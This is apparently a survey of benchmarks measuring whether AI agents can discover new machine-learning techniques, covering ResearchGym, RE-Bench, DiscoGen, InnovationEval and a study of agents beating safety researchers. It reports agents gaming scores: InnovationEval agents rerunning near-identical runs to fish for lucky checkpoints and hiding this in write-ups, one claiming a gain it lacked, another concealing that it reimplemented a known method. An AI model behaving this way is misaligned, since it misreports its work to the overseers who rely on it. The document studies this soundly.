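The models in both experiments are well over a year old, and current ones would almost certainly score much higher. The most similar experiment with 2026 models is in *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its 26 tasks involve GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's core computations on a graphics processor. Each agent works once with expert guidance and once without. The guidance covers the algorithm, data movement and low-level tricks, but includes no expert code.

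One task, for example, involves repeatedly updating a large rectangular matrix. The expert's idea is to combine several updates using smaller square matrices and apply the result to the large matrix only occasionally, which saves a lot of computation. An agent without guidance has to think of this idea or another that is just as fast.

Li and colleagues measured speed relative to an early working solution by another model, so a score of 2 means twice as fast. The experts' kernels scored 2.33. In a separate run, each agent wrote a design without code, and a language model scored it out of 100.

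| Model | Written design | Speed without guidance | Speed with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without their guidance, while Opus needed it to match them. The two OpenAI models' written designs scored almost the same, but Astra's kernels were about twice as fast. If the design scores are reliable, most of the speed difference comes from implementation.

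Guidance raised Opus's score by 67%, but Astra's by only 24% and GLM's by 14%. Astra probably gained little because it already had good solutions, and GLM probably because it had trouble using the advice. A small gain can therefore mean either that a model doesn't need the recipe or that it can't follow it.

However, it is hard to tell from these results how much the models relied on recall. Li and colleagues took the expert kernels from specialised systems such as vLLM and FlashAttention, whose code is public, so the models may have seen some of the designs in training. Even in the runs without guidance, where the environment provides no recipe, the model may well remember one.

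### Higher scores without new ideas

In early 2025, Nathani and colleagues tested five models on MLGym's 13 tasks and found that they could beat the baselines, usually by finding better hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much a model changes at each training step). The agents did not produce new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures, but some of their gains were still large. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the baseline classified 49.7% of images correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt reached 89.5%. People have published many recipes for CIFAR-10, so the agent didn't need to discover anything.

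DeltaML-Bench uses a stronger baseline. Its 48 tasks come from papers published after January 2024, and agents have to beat each paper's own published result. Two of the tasks also use CIFAR-10, and none of the 48 runs by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on those two improved on the published result. The contrast is probably due mostly to the baseline, because common knowledge is enough to beat a weak model, but a published method usually includes that knowledge already.

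Across all 48 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of six-hour runs with a standard harness and 33.9% with one that explores several solutions and returns to the promising ones. In 12-hour runs with the second harness, it succeeded 49.0% of the time. Both harnesses used the same model and information, so a model that scores low with one harness can do much better with another.

The benchmark counts any improvement over the published number as a success and does not assess whether the agent's method is new, so some successes may come from tuning or seed noise. In six of the eight combinations of model, harness and time limit, the median task showed no improvement. Auditors' checks flagged up to 47.9% of Claude's runs with the standard harness for gaming the score, and none with the search harness, but nobody measured how often those checks were wrong.

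### Is any technique entirely out of distribution?

Researchers call a technique out of distribution if it was not in the model's training data. A sceptic could argue that no technique qualifies, because all research recombines known parts. For example, Muon, a training method that came out of the NanoGPT competition, combines momentum, which is standard in machine learning, with an old procedure for transforming matrices, and a language model's training data surely covers both.

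This is true, and it means that novelty comes in degrees, but an agent can know all the parts without knowing which combination works. Fifty known techniques make 19,600 possible groups of three, and Zhao and colleagues' agents had time for about 20 training runs per task. A recipe specifies one combination, which saves the agent nearly all of that search. Without a recipe, the agent has to choose well among the possibilities, which makes the test harder even if every ingredient is familiar.

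New results from the same competition vary widely as evidence of discovery. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining kernels and removing repeated computation. Two other AI systems had already made improvements of 0.9% and 1.3%. No one had published a recipe for these improvements, but recipes for that kind of optimisation are easy to find. Muon was also new, and it is much stronger evidence of discovery. It was later used to train Kimi K2, a large commercial model.

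Builders therefore can't permanently certify a technique as out of distribution. Nathani and colleagues doubt that anyone can define scientific novelty formally enough for an agent to use. A test can use a weaker standard, which is that the technique has no public recipe and isn't obvious from closely related ones. How close is too close is a matter of judgement and changes with every new model.

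### Replication takes exploration too

But following a recipe may already be partly research, because papers leave gaps that the agent has to fill by experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without their authors' code and succeeded with 162. Of the 100 papers in Salunkhe and colleagues' own benchmark, only 20 gave enough detail to read off the computing time directly. In seven, the released model's documentation or configuration gave a different setting from the paper.

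A good result on a badly described method may be better evidence of research ability than a small gain on an open problem, so builders should not assume that every replication task tests only implementation.

Still, even an incomplete recipe gives the agent something to check its work against. In Salunkhe and colleagues' successful runs, agents that had to rebuild a method compared the rebuilt part with a number in the paper before spending much computing time on it. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it this way. When a technique has no recipe, the agent has no such number and must devise its own tests of whether the code does what it intended.

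## Where do research tasks without a published answer come from?

To test whether an agent can make discoveries, builders need problems whose solutions it cannot remember or look up. They can take a recent paper and remove its method, write a new problem by hand, or have a program assemble problems from ready-made parts. A recent paper's answer is published, but the model was not trained on it.

### Five tasks from 1,387 papers

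To build ResearchGym, released in February 2026, Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that had won awards or prominent slots at four large AI conferences in 2025. GPT-5 read each paper and filled in a form with details such as whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed. The team checked 100 of the forms by hand. Automatic filters then removed surveys, theoretical papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, leaving 90 papers.

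People chose the final five because many papers that passed the filters were unusable. One relied on datasets of more than 300 gigabytes that researchers had to request through a form. Another measured speed and memory use on one small device, so its published numbers would not apply to a larger processor. Only one paper in 277 became a task.

The tasks cover a wide range of machine learning:

- teaching a classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones;
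- matching images with text when the queries differ from those in training;
- splitting materials-science text into tokens;
- explaining a model's predictions about time series;
- choosing what a reinforcement-learning system should learn from its past experience.

The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to a different dataset or setting. Each task has one primary sub-task, which agents have to attempt first.

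GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is 30 September 2024, so the team used only conferences whose proceedings came out after January 2025. Researchers often post papers online long before the conference, and two of the five papers had appeared in October 2024, about three weeks after the cutoff. Agents could search the web for ideas, so the team filtered the results by date and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

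### Taking a method out of its code

Removing a published method from its code usually takes more than deleting one function. Garikaparthi and colleagues found pieces of methods in helper functions, in settings files that the baselines also used, and in the names of options. In the image-and-text task, they removed branches of code, withheld some settings files, changed the default options and cut the paper's new loss functions, the formulas that training is meant to minimise. They kept everything an agent needs to run the baselines, including the exact software versions. Two team members settled the doubtful cases by hand. The agent received a results table with a blank row for its own method.

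In some of these cases, every option has a drawback. The paper on learning new categories proposes a variant of LoRA, a common technique that adapts a model by training small matrices added to it. The paper's repository also contains ordinary LoRA code. Deleting that code would remove a legitimate baseline, but keeping it points the agent towards the right family of methods. The team kept it. In more than 20 rollouts on this task, every method the agents proposed combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important weights. The code may have led them to this approach, though agents also settled on a single idea in most of the other tasks.

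The team tried having language models do the cleaning, but the models did it poorly. Later in 2026, several groups automated most of the work. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), one agent turns a paper into a task and writes the evaluator, and a second agent reviews the result. A third agent has to reproduce the method, given the paper and the finished environment but not the first agent's implementation, the test data or the target score. If the checks fail, the environment goes back for repair, and the pipeline rejects it if the repairs don't work. This procedure is a good test of whether the task is feasible, but it doesn't prove that the environment contains no hints of the method, because the third agent already has the paper.

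*NatureBench* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with an independent review at the end of each stage. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) extends the approach across computer science. It deletes a paper's contribution from its repository and compares the agent's final version with the original code on tests the agent has not seen, a safeguard that ResearchGym lacks.

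### What agents achieved in ResearchGym

The paper's own evaluation scripts score the agent's code. Garikaparthi and colleagues treat the published result as a "soft upper bound", because an agent may find something better.

GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It obtained a valid score on the primary sub-task in 12 of the 15 attempts, but beat the baseline in only one, by 11.5%. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

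The one success was in the time-series task, which comes from a Spotlight paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The task uses two versions of CPD, a measure of how well an explanation identifies the data behind a prediction.

| Measure | Baseline | Published method | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |

The 11.5% is the average of a 31% rise on one measure and an 8% fall on a second. The rise is far too large to be seed noise, and the agent's method differed from the paper's. But the agent did worse than the baseline on the second measure, so the claim that it surpassed the published solution depends on averaging the two.

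Several other scores look better than they are because ResearchGym reports the agent's score divided by the published one. In the task about new categories, the agent's best rollout reached a ratio of 0.94. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the published method, which is a normalised gain of about −5. The gap between the baseline and the published method is only 1.3 points in this task. The team rejected some papers for gaps of one or two points, but several of the primary sub-tasks they kept have gaps just as small. A small real improvement on these would be hard to tell from noise, though most of the agent's failures were too large for noise to matter.

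Two commercial systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, did no better against the baselines. Each had one rollout per task, with 24 hours and $20. Codex produced a valid primary result on all five tasks and Claude Code on two, but neither system matched the baseline on any task. The team had chosen papers that postdate the frontier models of August 2025, but these two models are newer and may have been trained on some of the methods.

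The team also gave GPT-5 a short description of each withheld method as a hint, but it still didn't beat any baseline. In the reinforcement-learning task, it used the hint to plan a program that would generate artificial experience to learn from. The program never generated any, and the agent scored 71 against a baseline of 3,395. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. The evidence is thin, with one rollout per task, and the hint did seem to help with materials science, where the ratio was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for the best rollout without it.

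The agents made many ordinary mistakes in supervising their experiments during the rollouts. Claude Code once checked the log of a crashed training run at least six times, noticed that it had stopped updating about eight hours earlier, and decided that the output was probably delayed. In another session, it tried to remove duplicate processes and killed every Python program on the machine, including itself. GPT-5's results got worse when the team gave it a tool for running experiments in parallel. It cancelled three of those jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty.

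Performance levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best rollout on each task another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. The agents also avoided laborious work. The published solution to the materials-science task involved collecting thousands of documents and training a model on them, but the agents always wrote text-matching rules instead. These are all 2025 models, and much of what held them back was ordinary software work, which newer models do much better.

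### Problems written by hand

A published result may have taken its authors months, so an agent that falls short of it in 12 hours has not necessarily done worse than a person would in the same time. In *RE-Bench* (November 2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, directly compared agents with people given the same time. They wrote seven research-engineering problems from scratch. One is to write a faster GPU kernel, and another is to build a language model from a restricted set of operations. Each problem has a starting solution, a scoring function and between one and six H100 processors. They also wrote a strong reference solution for each problem, so a good answer is known to exist even though no paper contains it.

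Sixty-one recruited experts then made 71 attempts at the problems, each lasting eight hours, under the same conditions as the agents. This took nearly 570 hours of skilled work, on top of the time spent writing the problems. The experts made some progress in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

The agents of that time ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of these solutions barely improved on the starting solution, but a few were excellent. Both models wrote faster kernels than any of the nine experts who tried the kernel problem.

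These scores are out of date. METR has since made RE-Bench part of a larger collection of tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours and 20 minutes, with a wide margin of error. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the newly enlarged collection "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. These warnings concern the whole collection, but RE-Bench's problems, which were designed around an eight-hour working day, are probably among those now too easy to test the best models.

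Replacing such problems is slow. For the January version, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to hack. RE-Bench had been especially prone to hacking, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), perhaps because agents could read the entire scoring function.

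### Problems assembled by a program

An agent trained on only seven problems, or even 228, risks learning the quirks of those particular problems. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from video games, in which programs build new levels from stock pieces. Their generator, DiscoGen, covers 14 areas of machine learning. For each area, people prepared a working codebase, divided its algorithm into modules such as the loss function and the optimiser, and supplied several datasets.

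A short settings file then defines a task through seven choices: the area, the modules the agent must write, the datasets for development, the datasets for the final test, a variant of the codebase, the goal (performance, speed or energy use), and whether the agent's modules start empty or contain a standard algorithm. In one example, the agent must write the loss function and the neural network for a reinforcement-learning system. Both modules start empty, and the rest of the code, including the optimiser, is fixed. The agent can run experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

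DiscoGen scores the agent's algorithm on problems that the agent has not seen. After the agent finishes, DiscoGen discards any changes the agent made to the fixed files, and only then creates the code for the final test. The test uses the algorithm to train new models on two other problems, a robot arm and a survival game, and the score depends on how well those models perform. Tuning the algorithm to the development problems therefore doesn't help the agent unless the algorithm also works on other problems.

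The number of possible tasks in an area with m modules, d datasets and b codebase variants is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 2 and the 3 stand for the two starting points and the three goals. Each module is either written by the agent or fixed, which gives 2^m combinations, minus the one in which the agent writes nothing. Each dataset can be used for development, used for the final test or left out, which gives 3^d arrangements. The other terms in the last bracket subtract the arrangements that leave development or the final test without a dataset. Language modelling, for example, has three modules, four datasets and two variants, which gives 7 sets of modules, 50 arrangements of datasets and 2 × 3 × 2 × 7 × 50 = 4,200 tasks.

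The 14 areas together give about 99 billion tasks, but these are built from only 60 modules and 97 datasets, counted area by area, so many of them must be almost identical. Multi-agent reinforcement learning accounts for 98% of the total, because it has 17 datasets and each additional dataset nearly triples the count. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the area first and the task second. They found that a model's rank on one task only moderately predicts its rank on another, with an average correlation of about 0.4. But they measured this on a small set of tasks chosen to cover different modules, so we can infer little from it about two tasks that differ by one dataset.

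Of three models with downloadable weights tested on that small set, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, producing a working solution in 66% of its rollouts. The other two did so in 52%. When the agents had to write every module, the rates fell to between 18% and 41%. Many failures came from simple syntax errors, or from code that assumed the dimensions of the development data and broke on the test data.

The standard algorithms also did better than all three models. On the final tests, they scored 1,144 on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess, compared with 998 for DeepSeek. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means they would win about 70% of direct comparisons with DeepSeek.

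This comparison also shows the main weakness of generated tasks as a test of discovery, which is that a familiar method may solve a new combination of modules and datasets. Hidden test data only prevents the agent from memorising the answer to a task. An agent given an empty loss-function file can still fill it with a well-known loss function from memory and, judging by these results, would usually have done better that way than with its own design. When the files already contain the standard algorithm, DeepSeek produces working solutions more often (92% of the time, compared with 75% from empty files on the same tasks), but its algorithms often stay close to the original.

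Generated tasks are easier to justify as training material, which is how Cai and colleagues used theirs. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise a DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times, based on the agent's results. The agent's rating on the final tests was 965 when all 30 revisions used the same task and 1,067 when each used a different one. In areas of machine learning that weren't used in the revisions, the ratings were 983 and 1,024, a smaller difference with overlapping margins of error. The experiment changed the agent's instructions, not the model itself, but it suggests that a variety of tasks helps even when they are made of familiar parts.

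### How long the tasks last

| Source of tasks | What makes them go stale | How many | Is there a known good answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent papers with the method removed | New models train on the paper | Five from 1,387 papers in ResearchGym; many more if agents do the work | Yes, the published method |
| Problems written by hand | Solutions become public, or models outgrow the problems | Seven in RE-Bench | Yes, the builders' own solution |
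| Problems assembled by a program | Models learn the standard parts, though new combinations never run out | About 99 billion in DiscoGen, many of them nearly identical | A standard algorithm works, but there may be nothing better |

Tasks made from papers expire the most predictably, because newer models train on those papers. The newest papers in ResearchGym went online in June 2025, so the models of late 2026 have probably trained on all five of the benchmark's papers. Replacements are plentiful, since conferences accept thousands of papers a year and automatic pipelines can now search them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* drew on 5,878 candidate papers, and its agents see only a paper's starting premise and the unresolved problem it addresses. To stay ahead of models' training cutoffs, builders can also run a "shadow evaluation", which uses research that is not yet public. In *Can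 AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the original researchers reviewed the papers that agents produced.

Hand-written problems start out with no solution in anyone's training data, but they lose that advantage if their builders publish solutions. Wijk and colleagues published their environments and the full records of their agents' attempts, which lets other researchers check the results but also lets later models train on the solutions. Goldie and colleagues expect the same to happen to their fixed test set, and plan a private version with datasets they will not name publicly.

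Generated tasks come with no proof that an improvement exists, so an agent's failures in a test are hard to interpret. This matters less in training, because GRPO compares an agent's rollouts with one another and doesn't need a reference score.

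## How well do agents do when the technique is new to them?

Agents have so far done poorly at finding general improvements to language-model training that were new to them. The most direct evidence comes from InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye published in October 2026. They gave two frontier models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time each, and the better one achieved about 15% of the improvement that human researchers had made with a method from January 2026. But other agents have beaten experienced researchers on narrower problems. The difference probably depends a lot on how cheaply and reliably an agent can check its results.

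### A training method that learns from error messages

The method that InnovationEval withholds is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives each attempt a single reward. If a model writes a 300-token program that crashes because of one wrong token, GRPO makes all 300 tokens less likely. If every attempt in the group crashes, the model learns nothing. Yet a coding environment usually prints an error message that shows what went wrong, and SDPO uses that message:

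1. The model attempts the same question several times, as it does under GRPO.
2. The environment runs each attempt and returns feedback, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it.
3. The training software writes a new prompt for each failed attempt. It contains the question and a correct solution from the same group or, if no attempt succeeded, the feedback.
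4. With this prompt in its context, the model goes back over its original attempt. At each position, it computes how likely it would now be to write each possible next token. It does not write a new answer.
5. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the extra information, towards the ones it produced with it.

Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the extra information the "self-teacher" and the model without it the "student". In one example, a small model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its function includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in context, the model gives lower probability to the mistaken part of its answer and almost the same probability to the rest, although nobody has shown it a correct answer.

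The two algorithms differ mainly in how they compute advantages. The paper's version of GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward.

SDPO computes an advantage for each possible next token at each position:

A = log [ p(token | question, feedback, attempt so far) / p(token | question, attempt so far) ]

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, the advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If it raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the advantage is about +2.1. A token whose probability stays the same gets zero, so training mostly leaves the correct parts of a failed program alone. Training changes only the student's side of the comparison, because otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback. The method adds little computing time, since a model can score existing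 text much faster than it can write new text.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a reward and SDPO used successful attempts in place of error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Hübotter and colleagues tested two models on five subjects, and chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of the total improvement on these tasks after five hours of training. GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and subject, including biology with both models.

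An agent could know every ingredient of SDPO without having seen the paper. Researchers were already training models to imitate a stronger teacher's probabilities on the models' own attempts, and it was common to put an error message in a model's context and ask for a correction. SDPO's new step was to let the model act as its own teacher by showing it the feedback. SDPO is therefore a reasonable test of discovery, because an agent has to find a useful combination but doesn't need unfamiliar mathematics or components.

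### 3,000 GPU-hours without the paper

Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and a sandbox kept them off the internet. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Any method with a gain comparable to SDPO's would have counted.

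Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, which is generous for this kind of work. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions and tool use each took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, so the budget would cover roughly 125 such runs on similar hardware.

Of the two, only Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and a slow method can look good just because it does more computation. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the scope of the task, which reduced the figure to 15%. If SDPO's lead were 7.6 points, as it was on LiveCodeBench, 15% would be 1.1 points. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

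Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, though it claimed one in its write-up. Both agents inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. The records show that both recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking but leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

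The write-ups also described the methods' mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms had little effect. They barely acknowledged the existing work the methods drew on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups contained no direct untruths. Still, a reader who trusted the write-ups would have believed that both agents had invented something useful, so a person had to check each result by hand, which removes much of the benefit of automating the research.

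### Models that already knew the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before Owen and Bye finished their write-up. The SDPO paper was probably in these models' training data, so their runs show how well agents do when they don't need to come up with the idea themselves. In a separate run, Fable 5 was given the paper's text.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment, 35% before |
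| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training data | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training data | Below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5 | The paper's text | Below SDPO's |

Astra built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never mentioned it when describing its work. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

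An agent that lacked only the idea should have matched SDPO once it had it, so these runs suggest that execution is a problem too. One plausible reason is that a good training method can look bad until several details are right. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO trained much more stably when the self-teacher changed more slowly than the student, and when they used a different measure of the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities. An agent that implements only the central idea may get an unstable run and conclude that the idea doesn't work, and Fable 5.1 may have made this mistake.

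The run in which the agent had the paper's text is the cleanest evidence that execution is a problem, because a model relying on its memory of a paper may remember the argument but forget the settings. Execution also takes more than programming. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, the agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from AI as Normal Technology, names creativity and judgment as the current limits. An agent needs judgment, for example, to decide whether to abandon a promising method after a few bad runs.

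### One technique and a handful of runs

InnovationEval supports only limited conclusions because it has so far used one reference method, SDPO, which may be unusually hard or easy to find. SDPO's advantage over GRPO also depends heavily on the subject, so the share of that advantage an agent recovers would change with the choice of benchmarks.

The number of runs is also small. If an agent had a 20% chance of finding something as good as SDPO in a single project, two independent projects would both fail 64% of the time, so failure by both Sol and Fable 5 would be unsurprising. A 20% success rate would still matter a great deal to a company that could afford to run a hundred such projects. The results count against a high success rate, however, and the agents' methods were too weak to look like near misses.

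SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is a published success. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and an evaluation built from good papers leaves those out. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and budget, and no knowledge of SDPO. Some of those teams would probably do no better than Sol. RE-Bench included human attempts under the agents' conditions for this reason, but doing the same for a project of 3,000 GPU-hours would be very expensive.

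Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they note that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year ago would have scored far worse. The word "far" is hard to justify from results on one technique. There is much better support for the narrower claim that these agents could not reliably do this kind of project in October 2026.

### Twenty-five problems with no score to climb

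FrontierML, a newer benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences presented on 19 November 2026, covers far more problems. Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a news report from the same day, describes 25 open research challenges. They include reinforcement learning, self-distillation (the family of methods that includes SDPO) and training language models without backpropagation, the error-correction procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. Each agent has 12 hours in a virtual laboratory with H100 processors, data-generation tools, and collections of papers and datasets.

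A hidden evaluation scores the model or method that the agents submit. They never see how it works, so they have to devise their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. Synthetic Sciences regards this as a fundamental part of empirical research, and most other environments leave it out. An agent that repeats runs until one scores well by luck on its own measure gains nothing unless that run also scores well on the hidden evaluation.

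Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the five models tested, with an average normalised score of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of the 25 challenges, so even the best average reflects partial progress rather than a mixture of outstanding successes and failures. The two scales have different reference points, so the difference between 0.523 and Sol's 15% a month earlier doesn't measure how much agents improved.

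FrontierML is also a weaker test of how agents do with techniques that are new to them, because its agents can search a library of papers and the newest models may have trained on much of the relevant work. That makes it more striking that no agent got a top result, though 12 hours is a short time for problems as hard as replacing backpropagation. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the challenges with full records of the agents' work, so other researchers can check how the agents spent their time.

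### Where agents beat experienced researchers

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In that study, agents looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

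For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 and sent it to a separate evaluator. The results and code went onto a shared leaderboard, so each agent could build on the others' work.

The evaluator computed a normalised gain on each of three to five benchmarks. This gain was the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed.

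It then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore has to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified, whatever its safety score.

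Other precautions made it hard to score well dishonestly. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and could not change the description afterwards. This would have prevented some of the overselling in InnovationEval, where agents described their methods after learning which runs had gone well.

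For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

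These numbers exaggerate the agents' advantage. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. An idea that works on all but one benchmark also scores zero, which is especially hard on first attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. A researcher who could see which benchmark had failed to improve might well have fixed the problem quickly. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

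The second, more informative experiment compared 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On these problems, the quality of the first idea made little difference, and repeated testing and revision probably accounted for most of the agents' success.

The agents in this study had an easier job than those in InnovationEval in three respects. They could search the web, and their methods had to work but did not have to be new. They also started from models with no special training against the failure, whereas Sol and Fable 5 had to beat a strong baseline. An earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, comes closer to open research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That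 problem is open, but progress on it is still measured by a score that agents can work to raise.

### What a proof has that a training run lacks

Mathematics provides a more extreme case. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that month that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

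One of the problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lower it to 1.9992. The other problem is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of n points, and they lower its exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead in the new method. A 1% improvement in a machine-learning experiment could easily be seed noise, but in mathematics a proven improvement of any size shows that the assumption is false. A proof is also just as valid if it was the thousandth attempt, so a model can try any number of approaches and keep the one that works. Sol and Fable 5 did something similar with noisy training runs, which made their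 results less trustworthy.

An agent can also check a proof one step at a time, establishing each step before relying on it in the next, whereas a new training method may show no benefit until all its parts work. Checking a long proof can still take experts a lot of time, but they don't need to repeat the search that produced it.

Some machine-learning problems come fairly close to this. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which the judges average 200 runs of each solution. Averaging that many runs reduces the noise by a factor of about 14, which in the invented example would shrink it from 0.8 points to less than 0.06. Rerunning a method is good practice when the judge averages the results this way, though it becomes a form of cheating if the agent picks the best one. Fable introduced new ideas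 in this contest, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule.

When checks take less compute, agents can also make more attempts on the same budget. Chen and colleagues' agents scored about 150 methods per failure with some 75 GPU-hours of training, a fortieth of what each InnovationEval agent had. But the InnovationEval budget was also enough for more than a hundred full-sized runs, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference. The two studies also differed in their baselines, the agents' access to earlier research and the standard of comparison. Nobody has yet given the same agents the same problem and varied only how well they could check their results, so the importance of checking remains an inference, though a fairly strong one.

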